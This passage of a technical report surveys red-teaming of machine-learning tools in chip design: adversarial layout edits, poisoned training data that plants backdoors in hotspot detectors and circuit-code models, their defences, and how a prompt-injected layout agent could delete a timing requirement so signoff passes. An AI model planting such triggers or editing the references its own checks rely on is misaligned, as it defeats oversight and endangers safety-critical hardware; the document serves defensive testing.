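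Holtz and colleagues tested two predictors on CircuitNet, a public set of more than 10,000 layout samples. Their search, which had full access to each predictor, moved cells to increase the prediction error, returned any cell that left its tile, and kept only the most effective moves. The table gives results for one of the predictors, a convolutional network. The error is a normalised average over the map. Similarity compares the predicted map with the true one, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

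| Layouts | Error, ordinary training | Similarity, ordinary training | Error, adversarial training | Similarity, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.039 | 0.80 | 0.039 | 0.80 |
| 1% of cells moved at random | 0.042 | 0.80 | 0.042 | 0.71 |
| 1% moved by the attack | 0.106 | 0.45 | 0.043 | 0.70 |
| 5% moved by the attack | 0.147 | 0.43 | 0.044 | 0.72 |

Deliberately chosen moves almost tripled the ordinary predictor's error, while random moves barely affected it. A separate attack, meant to make layouts look free of congestion, moved 1% of the cells and cut the predicted congestion score by 88%, from 0.010 to 0.0012, with no change in the global routing.

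By the standard that Holtz and colleagues cite, a good predictor has an error below 0.2 and a similarity above 0.8. The average error stayed below 0.2 even under attack, so a team that checked only the error could approve a predictor whose map no longer resembled the real congestion.

Adversarial training removed most of the extra error, and the predicted score stayed near 0.011 under the attack meant to lower it. But similarity remained below 0.8, and the retrained predictor did worse than the original on random moves. Engineers would need to decide whether that loss of accuracy is acceptable.

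The definition of "imperceptible" protects the global routing, but it doesn't stop cells from overlapping or breaking other placement rules. A placement tool would separate overlapping cells, which might undo the attack. A red team should run that clean-up step before running the predictor, and discard any layout that fails the design rules.

More recent work on chips has focused on netlists. *NetDeTox* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that small rewrites that preserve a circuit's function can mislead graph neural networks, models that read a netlist as a web of connected parts. Those models do security analysis, so the result supports the general concern but doesn't show how often layout predictors would be misled.

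### A nuclear example from 2026

Other safety-critical fields also replace slow simulations with fast learned models, often called surrogates. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked four surrogates for a type of heat exchanger studied for advanced nuclear reactors. Each surrogate predicts pressure and flow at 3,977 locations from 102 inputs: the coolant's speed and temperature at the inlet, and the heat arriving at 100 points along the wall. On ordinary test data, all four were within about 1.5% of the full simulation.

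The attacker needed only the surrogate's outputs and searched using differential evolution, which keeps a pool of candidate changes, combines and alters them, and retains those that move the prediction furthest. Each changed input had to stay within one standard deviation of its training-data average, well inside the equipment's operating range.

Changing a single input, under 1% of the total, moved the prediction by more than 10% in at least 87% of cases for every surrogate. It moved the prediction by more than 30% in 9% to 25% of cases, and never by more than 40%. The paper's abstract links changes to under 1% of inputs with errors of up to 63%, but its results show that the largest errors required changing more inputs. Changing three inputs moved the most vulnerable surrogate's prediction by more than 30% in 94.5% of cases, compared with 1.0% for random changes.

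All the successful single-input attacks also passed a standard check for unusual outputs. A rule that only rejects strange-looking predictions would have missed them.

Roy and colleagues measured error against the surrogate's prediction for the original inputs. This makes sense for a false sensor reading, because the reactor hasn't changed. But even a perfect simulator would give a different answer if given a false coolant speed, so some of the reported error may not be a weakness of the surrogate. In a chip test, the altered layout is the one the factory would manufacture, so the team has to work out a new correct answer for it.

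An attack on one surrogate worked on another in only 2% to 36% of cases. A second predictor with a different design could therefore be a useful cross-check, at least until an attacker optimises against both.

### What to measure

Ordinary accuracy tests average over many layouts, which hides the errors an attacker would look for. *PhysEDA* (2026), for example, evaluates a voltage-drop predictor by the average correlation between its maps and the true ones. This measure is reasonable for comparing training methods, but a map that understated every voltage drop by half would still have a perfect correlation, even though the chip could fail.

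A red team should report the largest confirmed error under permitted edits. This is a lower bound on the worst case, because no search covers every edit. The result also depends on the search method. Against one of the nuclear surrogates, a standard gradient method succeeded in at most 6% of cases and differential evolution in 34%, so a team that tried only the gradient method would have thought that surrogate nearly safe.

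The important number for a hotspot detector is $m$, the share of real defects it misses under attack. The team should report the share it misses on unaltered layouts separately. Under attack, the team should count a defect as missed only if simulation shows that the altered layout would still print badly.

Those simulations can take up most of the computing time. If a search produces 500 apparent successes and each takes ten minutes to simulate, confirming them all takes about 83 hours. The team can save time by searching with the predictor alone and simulating only the layouts that change its answer. If there are still too many, it can simulate a random sample, because choosing the most convincing examples would bias the result, and report how many it checked.

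The memory vendor in the brake controller's scope can't move the customer's cells, so the attack that Holtz and colleagues used doesn't apply directly. It can choose where the memory's pins go, and the pins affect both the placement and the estimated wire density. The harm to look for is a bad ranking. Let $\hat p$ be the placement that the predictor ranks first, and $t(p)$ the congestion measured after routing placement $p$. The cost of relying on the predictor is

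$$R = t(\hat p) - \min_p t(p),$$

which is zero when the predictor picks the best candidate. The test compares $R$ for three versions of the memory: the vendor's original pins, pins moved at random, and pins chosen by the attack. Without the random version, the team couldn't tell an attack from a predictor that copes badly with any new pin arrangement.

Suppose, for illustration, that the flow produces 20 candidate placements for each version of the memory and each placement takes two hours to route. Routing one version would then take 40 hours. Testing the original, five random versions and the best result from each of five campaigns would take 440 hours, so the team would search with only the placer and predictor, then route only those eleven versions.

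The hotspot detector is outside the current scope. If the team starts using it to screen purchased macros, the vendor will have the same opportunity as the one in Liu and colleagues' study, and the scope should then include assist features among the vendor's permitted edits. That test uses lithography simulation only to establish whether a layout actually contains a hotspot. It does not determine whether a later simulation would catch the defect before manufacture, or whether someone poisoned the detector's training data.

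## Testing for backdoors planted in training data

The scope for the brake controller left poisoned training data to a separate exercise. In a poisoning attack, someone contributes training examples that plant a backdoor in the hotspot detector or the agent's language model. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, which an attacker has to work out separately for each layout, a planted trigger works on almost any layout it fits into. The attacker also never needs access to the finished model.

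### How poisoning works

Training data for layout predictors is often a common pool. Liu, Tan and colleagues, in *Poisoning the (Data) Well in ML-Based CAD*, name two people who could contaminate it: whoever creates or hosts a public dataset, and a dishonest designer whose finished layouts go into a company's own collection. Their attack on a hotspot detector takes five steps:

1. The attacker picks a small metal shape that already occurs in ordinary layouts, so that it looks innocent.
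2. The attacker adds the shape to layouts that print well, always in the same position and far enough from other shapes to satisfy the design rules.
3. The attacker simulates the altered layouts and throws away any that no longer print well.
4. An honest engineer trains the detector on the pool. The network finds the added shape only in good layouts, and learns to treat it as strong evidence that a layout will print.
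5. The attacker later adds the shape to a layout with a real defect, and the detector passes it.

This is a clean-label attack, meaning every poisoned example has the correct label. An engineer who re-simulates the whole training set will find no errors.

Ordinary accuracy tests don't help either. Let $a$ be the share of hotspots the detector finds when the trigger is absent, $r$ the share it misses when the trigger is present, and $q$ the share of hotspots in the test set that contain the trigger. The measured detection rate is

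$$(1-q)\,a + q\,(1-r).$$

In an ordinary test set $q$ is practically zero, so the result is $a$, however large $r$ is. Taking the test set from the poisoned pool doesn't change this, because the attacker put the trigger only into good layouts. The detector labels those correctly, so the poison may even improve the detector's score slightly.

### Results on hotspot detectors

The attack in *Poisoning the (Data) Well* hid 97% of the hotspots that contained the trigger. The attacker had added 7,586 altered layouts to about 177,000 clean ones, a ratio of 4.3%. At the reported 0.9 seconds per layout, preparing them would take about two hours on one processor core.

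A longer study, *Training Data Poisoning in ML-CAD* by Liu, Tan and colleagues (2020), used the same data to measure how little poisoned data the attack needs. At a poisoning ratio of 0.05%, the attack had almost no effect. The detector's output began to change between 0.1% and 0.3%, depending on the trigger shape, and at 3% the attack hid nearly every hotspot. The result for each ratio comes from a single training run, so these thresholds are approximate.

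The poisoned networks stayed accurate on layouts without the trigger. A nine-layer network still found 95% of ordinary hotspots, and its accuracy on good layouts rose by 2 percentage points. When the trigger was present, that network missed 96% or 97% of hotspots and a deeper one missed all of them. The deeper network also learned two different triggers at once without losing accuracy. Three other types of network were vulnerable too. All of these detectors are small and several years old, but the method doesn't depend on their size, and if anything the deeper network learned the backdoor more reliably.

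Liu and colleagues also looked for the poisoned layouts by plotting the training inputs so that similar ones lay close together, but the poisoned layouts were mixed in with the rest. When they plotted the network's internal activity instead, layouts with the trigger formed separate groups in the backdoored network but not in the clean one. However, they already knew which layouts contained the trigger, and they leave open whether this plot could lead to a defence.

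### The "Bias Busters" defence

The backdoor depends on the trigger appearing only in good layouts. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2020) break that pattern in *Bias Busters* without knowing what the trigger is. They make many variants of every training layout by moving a few edges slightly, then simulate each variant to label it correctly. Some variants of good layouts turn out to be hotspots. If the original contained the trigger, its variant usually does too, so the training data now includes the trigger in bad layouts as well as good ones.

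Few variants change label. From 2,194 poisoned layouts with 500 variants each, the method produced only 1,285 hotspots, but these were enough:

| Variants per training layout | Attack success, 9-layer network | Attack success, 13-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 84% |
| 3 | 68% | 38% |
| 25 | 23% | 5% |
| 50 | 8% | 4% |
| 100 | 11% | 4% |
| 500 | 3% | 1% |

Networks trained on clean data missed 18% and 10% of the same hotspots, so ordinary error accounted for a small part of the original 81% and 84%. With 500 variants, the defended networks did better than the clean ones. They also became more accurate on good layouts without the trigger, from 81% to 86% for the smaller network and to 92% for the larger.

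The test used only 106 hotspots with the trigger, so a 1% success rate means a single layout. Each entry again comes from one training run, which probably explains why the smaller network did slightly worse with 100 variants than with 50. The amount of poisoned data was also larger than in the earlier studies, at about 11% of the clean data.

Simulation takes most of the time. Making 500 variants of each of about 22,000 layouts would take up to 115 days on one processor core, compared with about 12 days for 50 variants. The work is easy to split among many cores, and the team only has to do it once per training set. Nobody in the study attacked the defence itself, which is a more serious concern. An attacker who knew about it might put the trigger only into layouts with enough margin that small changes never turn them into hotspots.

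### Backdoors in models that write circuit code

The closest published evidence for the agent's language model comes from the step before physical design, where models write hardware code. Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *RTL-Breaker*, trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on public circuit code with 4 or 5 poisoned examples for about every 95 clean ones. They tried five kinds of trigger:

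| Where the trigger sits | Circuit requested | What the backdoored model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| A word in the request | Adder | A correct but slower design |
| Words from a code comment, repeated in the request | Priority encoder | A wrong output for one input pattern |
| The module's name | Arbiter, which shares out access to a resource | An unfair choice for one pattern of requests |
| A signal's name | Data buffer | A buffer that fails to store one particular value |
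| A code structure, here the clock edge in use | Memory | A wrong value at one address |

The researchers counted how often each word appeared in the training code and picked rare ones as triggers. A rare word is unlikely to set off the backdoor by accident or to appear in an accuracy test.

They then ran two of the backdoored models on VerilogEval, a standard benchmark for circuit code. The model with the signal-name trigger scored 95% as high as the clean model, and the one with the module-name trigger scored 97% as high. Differences that small could pass for normal variation between training runs. Removing every comment from the training data would keep out comment triggers, but doing so cut the benchmark score by a factor of 1.62.

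Mankali and colleagues say that the backdoor worked reliably, but they give no attack success rate. *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, a 2026 paper on defence, reports tests in which one open model produced the planted circuit in about 46% of triggered requests when 1% of the training data was poisoned, and in 97% when 10% was poisoned.

A model that writes layout scripts could acquire a backdoor in the same way. For the brake controller, the trigger might be the memory block's name, and the planted behaviour might be leaving one timing requirement out of the script.

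### Semantic Consensus Decoding

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for people who use a model but can't inspect its training data. The defence assumes that attackers hide triggers in wording that doesn't affect what the circuit must do, such as "secure" or "clean code". Hiding a trigger in a real requirement, such as the number of bits, would be harder, because the trigger must be rare enough that users don't set it off by accident but common enough for the model to learn.

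A small language model first strips the request down to its functional requirements. The code-writing model then processes both versions side by side. At each step it produces a list of scores for the possible next words or word fragments (tokens), $\ell_{\text{full}}$ from the full request and $\ell_{\text{func}}$ from the stripped one. The defence combines them as

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{func}} + e^{-\beta D}\,(\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{func}}),$$

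where $D$ is the root-mean-square difference between the two lists and $\beta$ sets the strength of the defence. When the lists agree, $D$ is near zero and the full request has its normal effect. When they differ sharply, the model falls back on the stripped request.

The team tested three attacks on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. With the defense, average attack success on VerilogEval fell from 89% to 2.2%. On a second benchmark it fell from 93% to 1.4%, or to 2.6% according to another table in the paper. With the best competing defense on VerilogEval, which had a language model paraphrase the request, 24% of attacks still succeeded. The defended models solved as many benchmark problems as clean models, or slightly more.

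The paper's proof that the defence limits an attacker's influence applies only if a trigger moves every token's score by about the same amount. Under the proof, if a trigger shifts the scores by $\Delta$, at most $\Delta e^{-\beta\Delta}$ remains, which never exceeds $1/(\beta e)$. This bound treats $D$ as equal to $\Delta$. If the trigger moves the score of one token out of 32,000 by 10 points, $D$ is only about 0.06, and at the default $\beta = 1.5$ about 92% of the shift remains. The measured results therefore support the defence better than the proof does.

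The assumption about where triggers sit may not always hold. Yang and colleagues accept that a trigger phrased as a real requirement, such as a request for a debugging port, could survive the stripping, and they didn't test one. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the header that names the module and its signals, but RTL-Breaker's triggers include module names, signal names and a choice of clock edge. The only RTL-Breaker trigger they tested was the word "security", which the defence is designed to remove.

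Stricter stripping removes too much of what the model needs. Discarding the whole written request and keeping only the header cut attack success to zero, but it also cut the share of problems solved from 46% to 17%. Layout requests would be even harder to strip safely, because they are mostly things the agent needs, such as block names, file paths and clock periods. The defence also needs the model's scores at every step, which a team using a hosted model may not be able to get.

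### What a red team can do

Tracing the data comes first because the other checks depend on it. For each training example, the team records who supplied it, when, and which models were trained on it. If a contributor turns out to be dishonest, the team can retrain without that person's data. *Training Data Poisoning in ML-CAD* reports about 24 seconds for each pass through the data and at most 30 passes, so retraining a small hotspot detector takes at most about 12 minutes. The record will have a large gap for a purchased language model, because suppliers rarely disclose all of the training data.

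The red team should then test its detection methods by planting backdoors in copies of the model, as a positive control. One group poisons some copies and leaves others clean, and a second group, which doesn't know which are which, tries to tell them apart. The backdoors should vary in trigger shape, trigger position and amount of poisoned data, or the second group will only learn to find one kind. In the language model, the planted behaviour can be harmless, such as adding an odd comment to the script whenever a certain block name appears. The team must keep the poisoned copies away from the production system and delete them afterwards.

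Searching for triggers in a layout detector means looking for one small addition that hides many different hotspots. For a candidate shape and position $\tau$, let $H_\tau$ be the known hotspots that have room for it and remain hotspots in simulation after the team adds it. The score is

$$S(\tau) = \frac{\text{layouts in } H_\tau \text{ that the detector calls clean once } \tau \text{ is added}}{\text{all layouts in } H_\tau}.$$

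A backdoor should stand out as a $\tau$ with a score far above the detector's usual miss rate.

Tools made for photographs don't detect backdoors well in chip layouts. *Bias Busters* tried Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small change that pushes many inputs towards one answer, and the shape it recovered looked nothing like the real trigger. The tool didn't account for design rules, so a search for triggers in chip layouts should only add regular metal shapes at legal distances.

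With those limits, a simple search becomes practical. If the team tries 20 common shapes at each point on a 10-nanometre grid across a layout 1,110 nanometres wide, it has about 246,000 candidates. Testing each on 100 hotspots takes about 25 million predictions, which is manageable for a small network. The team can leave simulation until it has a short list. But if the trigger is a pair of shapes, there are about 30 billion combinations to test.

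Testers can also look for the trigger in the training set. In the published attacks, the same shape appears in the same place in thousands of layouts, all of them good. A program could count every combination of shape and position and flag those that occur with only one label. Liu and colleagues didn't try this, and an attacker could make it harder by moving the trigger around.

To test the language model, the team can use the attacker's method of listing the rarest words and names in the training data. It then puts each one into an otherwise normal request and uses the timing checker to see whether a requirement disappears. This works only for data the team can read.

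Testers can compare models trained on different data without guessing the trigger. Liu and colleagues divided their data among three hypothetical design teams, one of them compromised, and trained a separate detector on each team's share. In one test, the detector trained on the poisoned share missed 99% of hotspots with the trigger. A majority vote of the three detectors missed 7% to 15% across the tests, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary layouts.

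The remaining failures are about as frequent as simple probability predicts. The compromised detector always votes "clean", so a defect gets through if either of the other two also misses it. If each misses a share $p$ of defects independently, the chance of this is $1-(1-p)^2$, or about 10% when $p$ is 5%. A team that simulates every layout on which the detectors disagree would catch more defects, because one would pass only if both uncompromised detectors missed it. This would require more simulation, since the detectors will also disagree about many good layouts.

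This comparison assumes that the team knows who supplied which data, and the experiments included only one dishonest contributor. If all three shares included the same poisoned public dataset, all three detectors could have the same backdoor. For the agent, the team can similarly compare the specially trained model with the general model it was built from. That can expose a backdoor from the specialized training data, but not one the general model already had.

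If any of these checks finds a backdoor, retraining on clean data is the safest remedy. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* also describes SALAD, a system that removes unwanted behaviour from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The team should search again after any repair, since it may remove one trigger and leave another.

### Backdoors that no search can find

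Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no practical search can find some backdoors. In their work, the attacker trains the model, as an outside company might, rather than only contributing data.

One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. Let $f$ be an honest classifier with two possible answers. The attacker delivers

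$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the opposite of } f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature,} \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The signature can be hidden in tiny details of the input. Finding even one input on which $\tilde f$ and $f$ differ would require forging a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no tester with realistic computing power can find such an input by running the model. A tester who can read the model's internals might still notice the part that checks signatures.

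Another backdoor can stay hidden even from a tester who has the full model and all its training data. It works on a simple kind of model that transforms its input using fixed random numbers and then learns only how to weight the results. The attacker draws those numbers from a secretly altered distribution. To distinguish them from ordinary random numbers, the tester would have to solve a mathematical problem closely related to those behind some modern encryption. The proof assumes that this problem is hard, which is widely believed but unproven. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for a basic neural network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

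If a search finds nothing, the team therefore still can't be sure that a model from an untrusted trainer is clean. The result only makes particular kinds of trigger less likely, and tests with planted backdoors show which kinds the team can find.

The result is less discouraging if the team trains the model itself. In the hotspot studies, the attacker had no control over training, and the trigger had to be simple enough for a network to learn from examples. The team can search for a trigger that simple, although the proof doesn't guarantee that every poisoned model is detectable. Retraining the model with the team's own random numbers also removes the backdoor that relies on altered ones.

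For the brake controller, this is a good reason to train the hotspot detector in-house from traceable data, which takes only 12 minutes of computing. The team can't do the same with the agent's language model, but it can limit what a backdoor could achieve, for example with an approval check outside the model like the one in NetInjectBench.

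## Whether later design checks would catch a steered layout

A layout agent's output must still pass signoff before it reaches the factory. The signoff tools are conventional programs, so text planted in a datasheet has no effect on them. Each tool compares the design with a reference, such as the factory's rule file or an approved netlist, and reports any differences. An attack can get past a check by changing something the check doesn't measure, or by changing the reference along with the design.

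### The main signoff checks

| Check | What it compares | Reference it trusts | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design rules | The layout's shapes with limits on width and spacing | The factory's rule file | Two wires too close together | A legal layout of the wrong circuit |
| Layout against schematic | The circuit formed by the shapes with a netlist | The final netlist | A connection missing from the layout | A change already present in the netlist |
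| Logical equivalence | The function of two versions of the logic | The approved hardware code or netlist | A gate swapped for one with a different function | A slower circuit with the same function |
| Timing | When signals arrive with when they must arrive | The constraint files and cell libraries | A placement that makes a signal late | A requirement deleted from the constraint file |
| Power integrity | Voltage drop and current in the power grid with set limits | The limits and the assumed switching activity | A power grid too thin for the block | A thin grid combined with an activity figure that is too low |

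A clean design-rule report means the shapes obey the factory's geometric rules. The altered layouts in the hotspot studies would mostly pass this check, because the researchers tried to allow only legal edits. Simulating how the whole layout would print would catch the ones that are still defective, but teams use a learned detector largely to avoid that much simulation.

During placement and routing, the layout tool adds buffers and resizes gates, then writes out a final netlist. The layout-against-schematic check shows that the shapes match this netlist, and the equivalence check shows that the netlist still computes what the approved design computes. If the team skips the equivalence check, an agent could insert logic into the netlist and the layout would still match it. The equivalence check covers only function, so it would pass the slower adder that a backdoored model wrote in the RTL-Breaker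 experiments. Engineers usually set the equivalence checker to treat a purchased memory as a black box, so it checks the connections to the memory but nothing inside it.

Power integrity analysis relies heavily on assumptions, including how often cells switch. The tool uses this switching activity to estimate how far the supply voltage falls. If an agent halves the assumed activity, the calculated average switching current roughly halves, and an inadequate power grid may pass.

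All five checks also depend on their settings. Engineers sometimes have good reasons to waive a rule or exclude an area, and an agent that can edit the check scripts can make the same changes.

### The deleted timing requirement

The attack on the brake controller works by changing the reference. For each requirement $c$, let $d_c$ be the longest delay allowed and $a_c(L)$ the delay that the timing analyser calculates for layout $L$. Given a set of requirements $C$, the analyser reports the violations

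$$V(C, L) = \{\, c \in C : a_c(L) > d_c \,\}.$$

A requirement that isn't in $C$ can't appear in $V(C, L)$ for any layout $L$. Suppose the signal from the memory to the braking logic may take at most 2.0 nanoseconds but takes 2.6 in the finished layout. A check against the approved set $C_0$ would find a violation of 0.6 nanoseconds, but a check against $C_1$, from which the agent has deleted the requirement, would find none. Unless another requirement covers the same path, the check against $C_1$ would find no violation even if the signal took 10 nanoseconds.

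The deletion also makes a late signal more likely. Placement and routing tools concentrate on the paths closest to missing their requirements, so once the limit is gone, they are less likely to keep the memory near the braking logic. A deletion early in the flow can therefore do more damage than one just before signoff.

Timing tools can also list paths with no timing requirement, and the memory path would appear there if no other requirement covered it. But engineers leave many paths unconstrained on purpose, and the list doesn't distinguish those from mistakes. An attacker could loosen the requirement instead of deleting it, which would keep the path off the list.

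Forbidding the agent to edit constraint files isn't always practical. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Electronic Design Automation*, point out that ORFS-agent changes .sdc parameters in its normal search for better settings. They also describe LLM4SDC, which writes timing constraints from a specification. LLM4SDC's files were almost always valid in form, but its accuracy on false paths, which the analyser should ignore, was only 0.67. Wrongly marking a path as false has the same effect as the brake attack, even if nobody has attacked the pipeline.

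LLM4SDC's constraints reportedly improved slack, the margin by which signals arrive on time, by 29.4%. This could be a real gain, but slack also grows when the constraints are looser.

### Keeping the references independent

A signoff check is independent evidence about the agent's work only if the agent had no influence over the reference files used in the check. Each of these files therefore needs to come from outside the agent's workspace and have a reviewer other than the agent.

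For the brake controller, the team could keep the approved set $C_0$ in a store that the agent can read but not write. The agent would edit a working copy, and a change would reach signoff only with an engineer's signature. The final timing check would load $C_0$ with the signed changes. The rule file should come directly from the factory, and the team should verify its checksum just before the final run. The logic designers should supply the reference for the equivalence check. The scripts that run signoff should also be outside the agent's control.

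A design check that runs independently of the agent can still miss a steered layout if the attacker supplied the data it checks against. The memory vendor, for example, supplies the .lib file and any constraints shipped with the memory, so the customer has to check those numbers against another source, such as measurements from a test chip.

The reviewer's independence matters as much as the constraint file's. A second language model that reads the same datasheet may follow the same planted instructions. A human reviewer may struggle to spot a harmful change, because a constraint file can run to thousands of lines and most changes to it are harmless. A program can reduce the work by listing only the requirements that have been removed, loosened or given an exception.

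Some agents now write the checks themselves. DRC-Coder, another system in the survey, turns written design rules into checking programs, and it detected violations perfectly on its set of standard-cell rules. This could save a lot of work, but a team shouldn't let one agent both write a rule check and repair the layout to pass it.

### Acceptance evidence in research on design agents

The survey covers 115 agent systems for chip design made public by the end of August 2026. It is organised around handoffs, the points at which an agent passes files to a tool or an engineer. The receiver should accept the files only if they have the right format, meaning, configuration and version. Records of version and origin then show whether a test result applies to the files delivered. By this standard, a clean timing report based on $C_1$ is evidence about requirements that nobody approved.

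Liu and colleagues counted which systems report results from a checker, such as a simulator or design-rule tool, and which receive a separate reference, such as a trusted test program or known-good model:

| Type of system | Systems | Report checker results | Receive a separate reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revises or checks a design within one stage | 36 | 34 | 3 |
| Carries a design from one stage to another | 16 | 5 | 0 |
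| Starts from written requirements | 63 | 52 | 2 |
| All | 115 | 91 | 5 |

Seventy-nine percent of the systems report some kind of check, but only 4% have a separate reference. The 16 systems that carry a design between stages, including several that turn netlists into layouts, all report quality measures such as area or speed. A layout could score very well on these measures and still miss a requirement.

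The gap is somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest, because the survey counts timing targets and design rules as constraints instead of references, and at least 46 systems received constraints. The survey also counts only what each paper explicitly describes. Still, records such as logs, file origins and human reviews are also rare. They appear in 9 of the 99 systems that work within one stage or start from written requirements.

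Passing one check is often weak evidence that a design will pass the next. MEIC, which repairs hardware code, reached a 93% pass rate for syntax but fixed the circuit's behaviour only 78% of the time. PRO-V-R1, which writes test programs for circuits, scored 57.7% for functional correctness and 34.0% for robustly detecting faults.

Liu and colleagues worry mainly about a model that misreads a specification and then writes both the design and its tests, because the two can agree and both be wrong. The brake attack creates the same problem deliberately, since the layout agrees with a constraint file that the same agent has altered. The survey's counts don't measure how these systems behave under attack.

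### Tool confidence in ISO 26262

Car makers and their suppliers already have a method for deciding how far to trust a design tool. Part 8 of ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, covers confidence in the use of software tools. A team rates each tool on two scales.

Tool impact (TI) is TI1 if a malfunction couldn't introduce an error into a safety-related part of the product or let one go undetected, and TI2 otherwise. According to OneSpin's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, most tools are TI2. Tool error detection (TD) rates the team's confidence that something will prevent or detect the malfunction. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* gives the levels as high confidence (TD1), medium confidence (TD2) and everything else (TD3). Together, the two ratings determine a tool confidence level (TCL):

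| Impact | Detection | Confidence level | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | Any | TCL1 | No qualification |
| TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | No qualification |
| TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 | The team must qualify the tool |
| TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | The team must qualify the tool, and the preferred methods may differ |

The rating depends on how a project uses the tool, so the same tool can be TCL1 in one flow and TCL3 in another. In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues analysed a chain of 37 tools for writing automotive software and found that 11 would need qualification. After the team added checks and restrictions to the process, only one did. Many of these additions took little effort, such as asking someone to inspect a log of the compiler's settings.

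Their method lists a tool's potential errors and assigns each one to the measures that would prevent or detect it. The tool gets the worst rating of any of its errors. A layout agent is clearly TI2, so its level depends on detection. If the agent disconnects a wire, the layout-against-schematic check will find it, so the team could rate that error TD1. If the agent drops a timing requirement, it would be a mistake to assign the error to timing analysis, even though that is the natural choice.

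Slotosch and colleagues' software tests such assignments automatically and rejects one if no file passes from the step that makes the error to the step meant to detect it. Here a file passes from the agent to the timing analyser, so the software would accept the assignment. A person has to notice that the analyser also uses this file as its reference. If nothing else would detect the deletion, the error is TD3 and the whole agent is TCL3, however good the checks for its other errors are. Comparing the file with a protected copy of $C_0$ could return the error to TD1.

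A team that can't reach TCL1 has four ways to qualify a tool, which Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1* explains for chip design:

- Confidence from earlier use requires documented experience with comparable projects and an unchanged tool specification. This is difficult for a new agent, especially one whose hosted model can change without notice.
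- Evaluation of the tool's development process requires access to the supplier's internal methods. A company selling a layout agent might provide this, but it may not be able to do so for the language model inside.
- Validation means testing the tool on the project's own use cases. This is the recommended method for most chip-design tools and looks like the best fit for an agent.
- Development to a safety standard is rare for design tools, because no safety standard fully applies to them.

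Validation also has to cover how a tool reacts to abnormal conditions. The article's examples are incomplete inputs, incomplete installations and unsafe or undocumented settings. A hostile datasheet could reasonably count as an abnormal condition too, but a team could validate its agent against all of the article's examples without testing it on a hostile datasheet.

ISO 26262 will probably cover machine learning in more detail. In *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL Solutions expected a third edition in 2027, with machine-learning updates that include adapting the standard's software part.

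### Airborne hardware

DO-254, the aviation industry's guidance for electronic hardware, similarly starts with whether anyone independently assesses the tool's output. If someone does, the team doesn't have to qualify the tool. Otherwise, the requirements depend on whether the tool creates or verifies the design, how serious a failure would be, and whether the tool has a relevant history.

DO-330 gives detailed guidance on qualifying software tools. Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* explains that DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, uses DO-330 to define five tool qualification levels. DO-330's drafters also intended it for use in other fields, including electronic hardware. Slotosch and colleagues note that DO-178C sets a tool's level by whether the tool could insert or miss errors, regardless of whether other steps would catch them. That is stricter than ISO 26262, although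 a DO-178C project that fully verifies a tool's output generally doesn't need to qualify the tool.

DO-254's question of whether a tool's output is independently assessed suits layout agents well, provided the team interprets "independently" strictly. A timing report based on the agent's own constraint file is not an independent assessment, even if the timing analyser is fully qualified.

### Does strong signoff make red-teaming unnecessary?

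Zang and colleagues make the best case for relying on signoff. They argue that a language model only proposes scripts, while deterministic tools check whether the resulting layout is acceptable. They conclude that the final output is not probabilistic, even though the search for it is.

If planted text makes an agent disconnect a wire or place a memory too far away, the standard checks will usually catch the error, and the team loses only time. Teams with limited money should probably protect their reference files before paying for an elaborate red-team exercise, because this guards against accidents as well as attacks.

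The argument depends on the agent being unable to influence what the deterministic tools check against. Zang and colleagues themselves list malicious design-rule files and injected tool scripts among the threats to agentic chip design. They also describe a failed check as feedback that guides the agent's next attempt. This feedback normally improves the design, but an agent following planted instructions could also use it to revise a harmful change until it passed.

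Tool-confidence analysis also doesn't capture the difference between accidents and attacks. Slotosch and colleagues describe a potential tool error as something that can go wrong "according to Murphy's law", so their counter-measures only have to work against unintended faults. Suppose an agent could make 1,000 different harmful edits and signoff would catch 990 of them. If accidental errors are spread evenly across those edits, only 1% get through. An attacker who knows which ten edits signoff misses will use only those, so every edit the attacker gets the agent to make will get through. The memory vendor in the brake controller's scope has a working copy of the pipeline and can find those ten by testing edits on it.

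The team should close those ten gaps, but first it has to know what they are. Red-teaming is one way to find them, and it can also uncover harmful changes that nobody thought to list. If every reference is protected and a deterministic check covers a particular outcome, further attacks aimed at that outcome will reveal much less, and the testers should move on to other outcomes.

### Measuring survival through signoff

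To find out how much protection signoff adds, the red team sends the design files from each completed attack through the normal checks and the engineer's review, then calculates

$$\text{survival rate} = \frac{\text{completed attacks that pass every check and review}}{\text{all completed attacks}}.$$

Multiplying the survival rate by the attack success rate gives the share of all attacked trials in which a harmful design is ready for tape-out, the worst result a test can show on the severity scale. Nobody appears to have published a survival rate for a layout agent, so the numbers here are invented and assume 200 attacked trials for each outcome.

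| Steered outcome | Completed | Attack success rate | Survived signoff | Survival rate | Ready for tape-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid too thin | 20 | 10% | 2 | 10% | 1% |
| Connection missing | 16 | 8% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Timing requirement removed | 12 | 6% | 11 | 92% | 5.5% |

The timing attack is the most likely to reach the factory, although attacks on the power grid have the highest success rate. A combined survival rate of 27% (13 of 48) would not show this difference.

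Several mistakes can distort the result:

- The red team's own checker doesn't count as signoff. It knows which requirement to look for, and the production flow may contain nothing like it.
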